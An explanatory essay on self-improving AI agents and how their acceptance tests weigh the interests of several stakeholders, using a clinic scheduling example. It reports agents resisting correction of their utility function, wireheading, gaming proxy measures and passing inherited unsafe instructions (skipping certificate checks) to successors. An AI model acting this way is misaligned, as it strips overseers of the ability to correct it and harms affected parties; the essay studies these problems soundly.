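# Judging an AI agent's self-modifications when several parties have a stake

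## How a self-improving agent decides which changes to keep

A self-improving agent is an AI system that proposes changes to its own code, prompts, tools or weights and keeps the changes that pass a test. Prompts are the written instructions that steer a model in use, and weights are the numbers it acquires in training. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good discussed machines that design more capable machines, but working systems are much more recent. Most published systems are coding agents, which use a large language model to read, write and run code and can therefore edit their own.

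A self-improving agent usually decides whether to keep a change by giving the old and new versions a single score each and keeping whichever scores higher. This is sensible when everyone with an interest in the agent agrees on what the score should measure, but often they don't. For example, software that draws up hospital rosters or screens loan applications affects people who neither own it nor use it. Any person or group whose interests the agent's behaviour affects is a stakeholder, or party. A change that raises the score can leave one party worse off while another gains, so which changes the agent should keep depends on how its test treats each party's gains and losses.

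### Proposal, evaluation, adoption

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, divide the process into four stages: diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation. One of their examples is a coding agent that keeps submitting code fixes without testing them. The agent diagnoses the habit and proposes adding a line to its instructions that requires tests before submission. It then tries the altered instructions on coding tasks that played no part in the proposal. If they pass, the line stays and applies to all later work. A reminder that applied only to the current fix would not count as self-improvement, because it would not persist.

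The incumbent is the version now in use, the candidate is the changed version proposed to replace it, and the acceptance test is the rule that decides between them. A candidate may differ from the incumbent by one sentence or by a lot of code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, sort existing systems by the layer they alter: the prompt, a store of memories and skills, the model's weights, or the scaffold, which is the ordinary software around the model that decides when to call it and with which tools.

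Adopting a change matters more for a self-improving agent than for ordinary software because the adopted version proposes the next changes. A bad change can therefore persist after the conditions that produced it are gone. Pu and colleagues recount an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on an agent that could edit both the part that does its tasks and its own improvement procedure. The experimenters planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates. The agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean set of tasks.

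### Utility and expected utility

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A global utility function is a single utility function used to judge every version of an agent. Because the outcome of a change is uncertain, versions are usually compared by expected utility, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability.

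Suppose an agent's current version yields a utility of 10 for certain, while a modified version has an 80% chance of yielding 12 and a 20% chance of yielding 5. The modified version's expected utility is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5 = 10.6, so an agent that maximises expected utility adopts it despite the 20% chance of a worse result. The agent can estimate the probabilities from evidence, but the utilities have to come from somebody's view of what is good, and the calculation works equally well with anyone's view.

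### The Gödel machine: adopt only what you can prove

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes an acceptance test far stricter than any in practical use. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only if it first proves that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 results used formulas that refer to themselves. The machine's proofs are similarly about the program that produces them.

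The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which can be any standard learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. Its designers also supply axioms, statements that the proofs may take as true. These describe the hardware, the initial software, the rules of probability, whatever anyone knows about the environment, and the goal. Schmidhuber writes a typical goal as the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life:

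u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine at the current time t, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at step t, T is the last step of the machine's life, and E is the expected value. The function also accounts for the resources used in computation, including the search for proofs.

The proof searcher systematically generates pairs, each consisting of a candidate program and a proof. It stops at a pair whose proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. In simplified notation:

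u(switch to the candidate at time t₁) > u(do not switch at t₁)

If enough time remains before t₁, the machine then transfers control to the candidate, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. The proof need not establish the exact value of either side. For instance, it may be easy to show that doubling the speed of some subroutine is worth the brief time it takes to install the change, whatever the total utility is.

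The right-hand side of the inequality, the utility of not switching, already includes the value of every later rewrite the searcher could produce, because a machine that does not switch keeps searching. A proof that switching has higher utility therefore shows that the candidate is worth more than waiting for an alternative, not just that it is an improvement. Schmidhuber calls this result global optimality.

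"Global" is a weaker claim here than it sounds. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so the machine must pass over some changes that would help. If its time is limited, it must also pass over changes whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber offers a relaxed variant in which "at least as high" replaces "higher", so the machine may change itself as soon as it can prove that the change does not lower the total.

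Who chooses u matters more to the parties. The designers do, and the optimality theorem holds for any utility function they can write down formally. Schmidhuber's later retrospective, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), describes the goal as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function". Schmidhuber mentions that the designers could choose a function that rewards the worst case instead of the average. But the proof search doesn't check whether they chose well, so a rewrite that the machine has proved optimal can leave a party worse off if u omits its interests.

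### Measurement in place of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that makes a change and measures what happens, instead of requiring proof that the change will help. They consider such proof impossible in practice for most changes to a real AI system. For example, whether a coding agent would benefit from an extra tool for running tests depends on the model's training and the task, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another.

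The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, begins with one simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), proposes a feature that might have helped, and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on a small set of tasks, and on more if it does well. The language model stays the same, so any gain has to come from the scaffold (the code around the model).

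After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real faults reported in open-source Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The successful changes were ones a human engineer might make, such as viewing files by line instead of whole, replacing a single string instead of rewriting a file, and making several attempts and choosing the best. Two comparison runs did worse: one in which the original agent made all the modifications, and one in which the system always built on its latest version.

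Expected utility survives in this set-up in a reduced form. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, a successor to the DGM, write it out:

U(a) = E[ r(a, τ) ], with the task τ drawn from a distribution D

The result r(a, τ) is 1 if agent a solves task τ and 0 if it fails. U(a) is then the expected share of tasks that the agent solves, and a benchmark run estimates it. The choice of tasks and the checker that marks them now specify everything that the Gödel machine's designers would have written into u.

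The DGM archives any new agent that runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. A higher score makes an agent more likely to be chosen as a parent, and already having many offspring makes it less likely. Twice in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, a new version scored below its parent but had descendants that beat all their predecessors. A rule that rejected every lower-scoring version would have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent. The agents could change their own code but not the selection procedure, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues had fixed in advance.

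Other researchers have since changed how evidence is used in the decision. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by the results of all their descendants. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, cite a score of 56.7% for it on 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine lets an agent compare its own failure with another agent's attempt at the same task before it edits anything. Liu and colleagues report a rise from 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and from 50.8% to 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks. These scores don't rank the two methods, since the language models and starting agents differ. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical certificate that limits the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement.

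A like-for-like comparison came in November 2026. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, a team that includes Schmidhuber, started three methods from the same agent. The DGM and the HGM used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, to steer their search. The team's own method, ELITE, used no task scores at all. It builds seven separate modifications of the same parent, has the language model read the resulting code, and combines the parts that fit together. The combined version replaces its parent if it passes mechanical checks, for instance that the program compiles and its tools respond. Otherwise the parent stays. Afterwards the team tested the finished agents on the same 60 tasks and on two benchmarks that had steered none of the searches. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash the success rates, in per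 cent, were:

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro (steered the DGM and HGM) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| HGM | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

The DGM gained almost 27 points on the tasks used to choose its parents and nothing on the others. This result is tentative because the figures are averages of three runs, and with a different language model the DGM gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, though again none on Polyglot. In the 2025 experiments, an agent improved on SWE-bench also kept much of its gain on Polyglot, where it scored 28.9%, up from 14.2% at the start.

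Darzi and colleagues address the same worry by separating the tasks that steer the search from the tasks that measure the result. Over twelve runs on Polyglot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, their method raised the held-out score from 57.4% to 65.2%. Improvement can therefore extend beyond the tasks that steered the search, but the test doesn't guarantee this because its score reflects only what it measures.

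People still direct the work at the large laboratories, but AI systems now do much of it. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision. OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) to have a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that take a few days, while people set the priorities. These are the companies' own measurements.

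### Comparing versions party by party

A benchmark gives each version of an agent one number. If the agent affects three parties, each version can instead get three numbers, one for how well it serves each party. But these lists can't always be ranked. With two parties, for example, a version that scores (60, 40) is neither higher nor lower than one that scores (40, 60) until someone decides how to weigh the parties' scores against each other.

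Some comparisons do not need that decision. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An option is Pareto-optimal if no available option is a Pareto improvement over it. The Pareto front is the set of all Pareto-optimal options.

People often confuse Pareto improvement with Pareto optimality. Whether a change is a Pareto improvement depends on how it compares with the incumbent, the version the parties have now, while Pareto optimality depends on how an option compares with everything else available, and the incumbent has no special standing in that comparison. A Pareto-optimal option can therefore leave someone much worse off than they are now. A Pareto improvement can also fail to be Pareto-optimal, because another available option would be better for everyone.

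### A clinic's scheduling agent

For example, a clinic might use a self-improving agent to assign appointments and shifts. Its behaviour affects management, who want full use of rooms and equipment, patients, who want short waits, and night staff, who want rotas they can plan their lives around. Each version of the agent gets a score from 0 to 100 for how well it serves each party. The current version scores 50 for all three, and the agent has proposed three candidates to replace it.

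Candidate A fills late slots at short notice. Management gains a lot, patients gain a little, and the night staff lose control of their evenings. Candidate B corrects some double bookings and changes little else. Candidate C reorganises the evening clinics, which helps management and patients considerably but is slightly worse for the night staff.

| Version | Management | Patients | Night staff | Average, management and patients | Average, all three | Pareto improvement on the incumbent? |
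|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | – |
| A | 70 | 55 | 30 | 62.5 | 51.7 | No |
| B | 52 | 51 | 50 | 51.5 | 51 | Yes |
| C | 60 | 60 | 48 | 60 | 56 | No |

If the clinic's utility function includes only management and patients, weighted equally, A scores highest at 62.5, and the night staff's fall from 50 to 30 is not counted. C scores highest, at 56, when all three parties have equal weight.

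A small weight on the night staff is enough to make that difference. Let w be their share of the total weight, and let management and patients split the rest equally. A then scores 62.5(1 − w) + 30w and C scores 60(1 − w) + 48w, so C overtakes A once w passes about 12%. B overtakes C only when w passes about 81%. C scores highest between those two points, so people who disagree sharply about how much the night staff should count could still agree on the change. They would have to accept, though, that a point on one party's scale is worth a fixed number of points on another's.

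Under the Pareto test, the agent adopts a candidate only if it makes at least one party better off than under the incumbent and no party worse off. This requires no rate of exchange between one party's points and another's. A fails because the night staff would lose 20 points, and C fails because they would lose 2. Only B passes, with a gain of 2 points for management and 1 for patients. The size of a loss makes no difference under this test, and neither do the 10 points that management and patients would each have gained from C.

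All three candidates are Pareto-optimal. A is the best available for management, C is the best for patients, and B is better for the night staff than A or C. The incumbent is not Pareto-optimal, because B improves on it without making any party worse off. A version that scored (51, 50, 50) would pass the Pareto test against the incumbent, but it would not be Pareto-optimal either, because B serves management and patients better and the night staff equally well.

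If the clinic had adopted A last year, no other version would now pass the Pareto test, not even a return to the old (50, 50, 50), because each would lower management's score. The Pareto front would still consist of A, B and C.

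## What happens when the score leaves someone out

When the clinic's score covers only management and patients, its agent prefers candidate A. The night staff are then an omitted party, a stakeholder with no weight in the utility function. A score can also give a party too little weight, measure its interests badly, or miss it because nobody knew the agent affected it. Each of these problems needs a different fix, even though the party may suffer the same loss.

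### Four faults

If a party has zero weight, nothing that happens to it changes the score. The clinic's agent, which gives the night staff zero weight, would replace the incumbent, at (50, 50, 50), with a version at (50.1, 50, 0), because the average for management and patients rises from 50 to 50.05. It would pass over a version at (50, 50, 100), because that average stays at 50. The agent would therefore accept any loss to the night staff for the smallest gain in that average. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates this with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase on the way. Such an agent may badly disrupt its surroundings for "even a tiny advantage" in its task.

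*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives a reason to expect that indifference will hurt the night staff on average, though in principle it could help them just as often. The reason is that the present state of the world partly reflects what people want. A rota that has run for years, for instance, probably contains many swaps and habits that suit the people on it, and an agent that rearranges it for other reasons will tend to disrupt those arrangements.

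Giving the night staff a small weight may not be enough. The clinic's agent still chooses A if their weight is less than about 12% of the total. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study functions that include everything people care about but trade the parts off at the wrong rates. They prove that when the possible outcomes are bounded, any Pareto-optimal outcome, however bad by people's true values, scores highest under some function that increases with every part. Their example is a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but trades them off at the wrong rate and gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The proof shows that such functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one. The agent does at least reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, but candidate A is also Pareto-optimal.

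A score can also include a party's interests at a fair weight but measure them with a bad proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for what people want. Suppose the clinic measures how well the rota serves the night staff by how many days ahead the agent publishes it. The agent could then publish every rota a month early and rewrite it the day before it takes effect. The night staff's score would go up while their evenings became less predictable. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) describes a real case in which online platforms maximised clicks as a proxy for enjoyment and addicted many of their users.

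This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), strong optimisation of a measure becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors in the measure become more common relative to extreme values of the goal.

Sometimes nobody knows that a party has a stake. Suppose candidate C's reorganised evening clinics send more patients to a nearby hospital's emergency department. None of the clinic's three scores would show it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gives the example of engineers who set out to modernise the world and increased pollution, which neither they nor the societies that supported them wanted.

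Neither an unknown party nor a party with zero weight affects the score. But the clinic can add the night staff tomorrow because it knows about them, while it can't add a hospital it hasn't thought of. A general instruction to avoid side effects only partly makes up for this, because an effect that is good for one agent may be bad for another, as *Be Considerate* (2021) points out.

### Optimising an incomplete score

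In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete score leads to a bad result overall. In their model, a person gives a robot a score to raise, called the proxy. The state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the person's true utility U increases with each of them, but the proxy depends on only J of them, where J < L. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also increases with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot gradually changes the state to move the proxy towards its highest attainable value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell meant the attributes to be things that one person cares about, but an attribute can equally be the welfare of one party among several.

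If the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly, which would free resources without changing the proxy, and then spend those resources on an attribute the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, since the floor may be high or the missing attributes may matter little. The main theorem gives a condition under which it can become one. For every utility level u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have a utility of at least u must form a compact (here, closed and bounded) set. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or push utility below u. Diminishing returns and rising costs both tend to have this effect.

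If compactness holds, then for any utility level u, however low, and any continuous proxy that increases with the attributes it covers but leaves at least one out, there is a threshold for the missing attribute's floor. If the floor lies below that threshold, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower, whatever method the robot uses. Conversely, without compactness, the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy.

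Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. When the proxy included revenue and engagement quality, true utility rose for a while and then dropped quickly. Every other pair of attributes also eventually produced a loss.

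The turning point is easier to follow in a smaller case, where three parties receive amounts a, b and c from a total supply of 30. True utility is ln a + ln b + ln c, so an extra unit is worth less to a party that already has a lot. The proxy is ln a + ln b, and the agent treats those two parties equally.

| a | b | c | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 4.83 |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 5.05 | 6.66 |
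| 14.5 | 14.5 | 1 | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| 14.95 | 14.95 | 0.1 | 5.41 | 3.11 |

Half the supply is unused at the start, so the agent can raise a and b without reducing c, and true utility rises with the proxy. Once the supply runs out, any further increase in a and b must be taken from c. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by 0.06 while true utility falls by 2.24. True utility drops below its starting value when c falls below about 0.58, and it continues to fall without limit as c approaches 0, while the proxy never exceeds 5.42. The best division is 10 each, with a true utility of 6.91, but an agent that started there would move away from it because the proxy there is only 4.61. The example fits the theorem exactly if the attributes are the logarithms of the amounts, since logarithms have no lower bound.

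### When is maximising a proxy harmful?

The philosopher Neth raises two objections to this account in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The first is that the theorem applies only if the missing attribute can fall far enough. In Neth's example, the attributes are happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative, 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20, and true utility is x + y. An agent that maximises x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If it starts at (3, 3), true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), true utility rises from 4 to 4.25, because y cannot fall below 0 and so loses less than x gains. Compactness holds in both cases.

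The other objection is that compactness rules out any true utility function with a lower limit. The theorem is therefore silent wherever things can get only so bad, yet maximising a proxy can do harm there too. In place of compactness, Neth proposes two conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every possible state that maximises true utility, at least one missing attribute is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: some missing attribute is above its floor now, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present state.

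Under Minimal Balance, an agent that maximises the proxy never ends in the best possible state, though it may still improve on the present one. Under the stronger Actual Balance, it eventually leaves things worse than if it had done nothing.

For the clinic, Actual Balance means that every version that leaves the night staff at 0 is worse than the incumbent. Whether this holds depends on how the clinic combines the three scores. A version at (90, 80, 0) would have a plain average of 56.7 and beat the incumbent, so Actual Balance fails under that method if such a version is possible. If the clinic sums the logarithms of the scores instead, no version that leaves the night staff at 0 can beat the incumbent. Neth's results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins.

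### What self-modification adds

One remedy is to revise the score when someone notices it has gone wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can guarantee improvement if the agent wastes nothing, works slowly enough for people to keep up, and its proxy always covers the attributes that matter most at the margin. In the second row of the table, for example, an extra unit is worth about 0.2 to the omitted party and 0.08 to each of the others, so the revised proxy should include c. Neth objects that people who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy. Revision also requires the agent to let people change its score, and an agent that can modify itself may have a reason to refuse.

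*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent that can rewrite themselves. A hedonistic agent judges each future by the utility function it will have then, so it does best by adopting a function that gives every outcome the top score. An ignorant agent judges by its present function but doesn't foresee that a rewrite will change its later actions, so it is indifferent to rewriting itself and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its present function.

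Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it still acts optimally by the original function. Suppose an agent built to win at chess discovers a command that permanently sets its score to the maximum. A realistic agent won't use the command, because its successor would have no reason to win games, which is a loss by the present function.

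The same reasoning leads a realistic agent to keep a utility function that leaves someone out. Suppose someone proposes adding the night staff to the clinic agent's utility function with equal weight. The altered agent would choose C instead of A. Under the present function, C is worth 60 and A is worth 62.5, so a realistic agent counts the correction as a loss of 2.5 points and rejects it. Everitt and colleagues list this as a problem with realistic agents, because the agent will resist if its designers specified the function wrongly and want to change it.

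The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cannot edit the procedure that selects them, so if its benchmark omits someone, people can correct the omission by changing the benchmark. Researchers have also looked for goals that give an agent no reason to resist having those goals updated. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls such a goal corrigible, and calls it recursively corrigible if any agents it leads the first agent to create also have recursively corrigible goals.

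Even then, the agent must be able to learn from the correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that edits that improve the agent's current performance can weaken this ability, for example by expanding its capacity so much that it can no longer generalise from a limited set of corrections.

Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop that assumption. Their agent's initial choice falls short of the best by at most ε in expected utility. It also discounts the future, multiplying the value of utility by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With utility between 0 and 1 at each step, its expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

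min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

At the start, the agent discounts a loss at step t by a factor of γ^(t−1), so an agent that tolerates a small loss now can accept a rewrite that causes a much larger one later. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss rises from 0.1 at the first step to 0.74 at step 20, and by step 45 it reaches 10, the most utility the agent could ever obtain. This worst case assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody can correct it. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do so badly.

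They find no such growth for an agent that perfectly optimizes a slightly wrong utility function. If the function is never off by more than ε, the agent loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ), however often it modifies itself. But leaving a party out is rarely a slight error. When the clinic's management and patients are at 100 and the night staff are at 0, the two-party average is 33.3 points out of 100 higher than the three-party average. If ε is one third, the bound allows a loss of two thirds of the total attainable utility.

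### Six small updates

Leaving a party out of the score can do a lot of damage even if the agent never changes its utility function. Suppose each update to the clinic's agent gives management 4 points and patients 3 points and takes 5 from the night staff. If all three start at 50, after six updates management has 74, patients have 68 and the night staff have 20, while the agent's score has risen from 50 to 71.

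No single update looks alarming, because each takes only 5 points from the night staff, while Candidate A would take 20 at once. But every adopted version becomes the incumbent for the next comparison, which therefore doesn't count the earlier losses. Later updates may also build on earlier ones, since an agent that has acquired a tool for filling late slots will probably find more ways to use it.

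The equal-weight average of all three parties also rises, from 50 to 54, because each update adds 7 points and removes 5. Giving the night staff equal weight would not have stopped any of the six updates. To stop them, the night staff would have needed more than about 41% of the total weight. The sum of logarithms, however, rises for two updates, falls at the third, is below its starting value by the fourth and ends at 11.52, down from 11.74. Even after the clinic includes everyone, whether the six updates together count as progress depends on how it combines the scores.

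### Do omitted parties gain from general competence?

People whose interests are missing from the score often gain from a more competent agent. If candidate B's correction of double bookings also meant that evening clinics finished on time, the night staff would benefit even though the score gives their interests no weight. The Darwin Gödel Machine's better editing tools caused no obvious harm to anyone.

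This works while there is waste to remove. In the resource example, true utility rose by 1.83 while the agent was using up the idle half of the supply. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove something similar for their model. Near the starting point, raising the proxy also raises true utility if the proxy covers the attributes that matter most at the margin and the agent gives up other attributes only when that helps raise the proxy. Without the second condition, an agent could destroy an enormous amount of an attribute missing from the proxy for a tiny gain, and the safest policy would be to switch the agent off immediately.

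Even with the restriction, the result concerns the total. In the resource example, c stayed at 5 throughout the good phase. An omitted party gains only if its interests align with those of a party in the score, as when better bookings both shorten queues and let shifts end on time.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that maximise a fixed objective defined on outcomes. Under its conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent of suitably limited capability produces valuable outcomes, but a sufficiently capable one produces a catastrophe. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single code change accepted, let alone cause serious harm. The paper's catastrophes involve agents far more capable than a clinic's scheduler, but the scheduler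 could also run out of harmless improvements.

Shorter queues come with better shifts as long as the agent shortens queues by fixing bookings. Once it has fixed them, the remaining way to shorten queues may be to keep the clinic open later. Neth uses the resource model to explain that such correlations disappear under optimisation because the agent eventually depletes whatever the proxy leaves out. The night staff can therefore expect to benefit most from early updates, while the agent still wastes a lot. The score keeps rising after those updates run out, so it can't be used to tell when that happens.

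## The case for one utility function that includes everyone

The clinic's agent harms the night staff because its score leaves them out, so the most direct fix is to include them. The acceptance test can stay the same, and only the weights change. The argument for this starts from what an agent needs in order to choose at all and uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to derive a weighted sum of everyone's interests.

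### Why a choosing agent needs a ranking

An agent with an incumbent and three candidates has to run one of the four. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that its preferences must therefore be complete and transitive, because otherwise they may not single out a best option. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent also has to rank lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms for such rankings, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate for artificial agents:

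- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: mixing X and Y with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them it prefers.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

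Preferences satisfy all four if and only if some utility function ranks every lottery by its expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, like a temperature scale.

The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each switch. After three switches it has the option it started with and less money. Or suppose it prefers an apple to a banana, but prefers a coin toss between a banana and chocolate to a toss between an apple and chocolate. If it holds the apple toss, it will pay to replace the apple with a banana. If the toss then gives it the banana, it will pay again to swap that for an apple. Whichever way the coin lands, it ends up with what the original toss would have given it, minus one or two payments.

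Gaps in the ranking can also lead an agent to a worse version. Suppose the clinic's agent ranks one version above another only if it is a Pareto improvement, and switches freely between versions it cannot rank. It could go from B, at (52, 51, 50), to C, at (60, 60, 48), and from C to a version at (51, 50, 50). It never switches to a version it ranks below its current one, but it ends up with a version that is worse than B for management and patients and no better for the night staff. This can happen without anyone trying to exploit the agent, because a self-improving agent generates its own series of versions to consider.

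This argument is weaker against gaps than against cycles. The agent could avoid the loss by never adopting a version worse than one it has already given up. It would then have to remember those versions, and its choices would depend on its history.

With a single utility function, the agent's history doesn't matter. A clinic that had adopted A could not switch to B or C under the Pareto test, but under the equal-weight average the agent would move from A, which scores 51.7, to C, which scores 56, as soon as somebody proposed C. It could never return to an option it had left, because every change it adopts raises the average.

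### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked what follows if the axioms hold both for each person and for whoever chooses on their behalf. In the terms used here, the theorem has three premises:

- Each party's preferences between lotteries satisfy the four axioms, so party i has a utility function uᵢ.
- The agent's preferences satisfy them too, so it has a utility function W.
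- If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent.

It follows that W is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, plus a constant:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Parties with different beliefs may do better by bargaining.

The theorem can be proved by describing each lottery as a list of the parties' expected utilities. Two lotteries with the same list are equally good by the third premise, so W depends only on the list. For example, a coin toss between versions at (60, 50, 50) and (50, 60, 50) gives every party the same expected utility as a version that gives (55, 55, 50) for certain. All three parties are indifferent between the two options, so the agent must be too. Because the agent maximises expected utility, it values the toss at the average of W(60, 50, 50) and W(50, 60, 50), so W(55, 55, 50) must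 equal that average. The same reasoning applies to any mixture in any proportion, and a function that always behaves this way is a weighted sum plus a constant.

These premises still allow a weight to be zero or negative. Excluding such weights requires strengthening the third premise to the strong Pareto principle, under which the agent must also prefer any Pareto improvement. Raising the night staff from 50 to 100 while the others stay at 50 must then increase W, so the night staff's weight must be positive. The clinic's agent is indifferent to that change, so it violates the principle.

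On this view, leaving a party out is an error in the weights, and the clinic should correct it like any other error in the score. The correction doesn't have to be exact, because C scores highest whenever the night staff have between about 12% and 81% of the total weight.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and it applies only to scores that are utilities. If the night staff would rather have 50 for certain than a coin toss between 40 and 60, their scores are not utilities. The clinic would have to convert the scores to utilities before adding them up.

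### Can one number express any goal?

Researchers have argued about a similar question in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, which are numbers it receives as it acts. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of these rewards. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, went further and proposed that maximising reward could account for intelligence. They acknowledged that an agent may have several objectives, but held that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them.

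Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that some goals cannot be represented by a single number. One example is a lexicographic ordering, which compares options on one objective and considers the others only to break ties. If the clinic always puts the night staff first, it ranks B above the incumbent and the incumbent above C. Continuity requires some mixture of B and C to be exactly as good as the incumbent. But even a tiny chance of C takes the night staff's expected score below 50, which makes the mixture worse than the incumbent, and B for certain is better than the incumbent. Since no mixture is exactly as good, no utility function can rank these lotteries by expected utility.

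Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with separate rewards adapts faster when priorities change, because it can learn in advance how to act under other weights. An agent that sees only the total can't. This matters to a clinic that expects to correct its weights. They add that an agent maximizing a weighted sum can never choose some Pareto-optimal options, which is one reason to keep several objectives.

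Bowling and colleagues set out to settle the reward hypothesis by working out exactly what it requires. If preferences between histories satisfy the four axioms, the reward for the latest step can always be the utility that the step adds to the history so far. Calculating that reward may require a memory of everything that came before, however. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utility by a fixed factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The utility of a history h preceded by t is then

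u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for step t.

A clinic could easily have a goal that breaks the fifth axiom, such as that nobody should work two public holidays in a row. Taken alone, a holiday that Anna works is as good as one that Ben works. But if Anna worked the previous holiday, it's better for Ben to work the next one. Adding the same first step to both options has created a difference in their value, which multiplying zero by γ(t) can't do. A reward based only on the latest rota couldn't capture this goal unless the rota also recorded who worked the last holiday.

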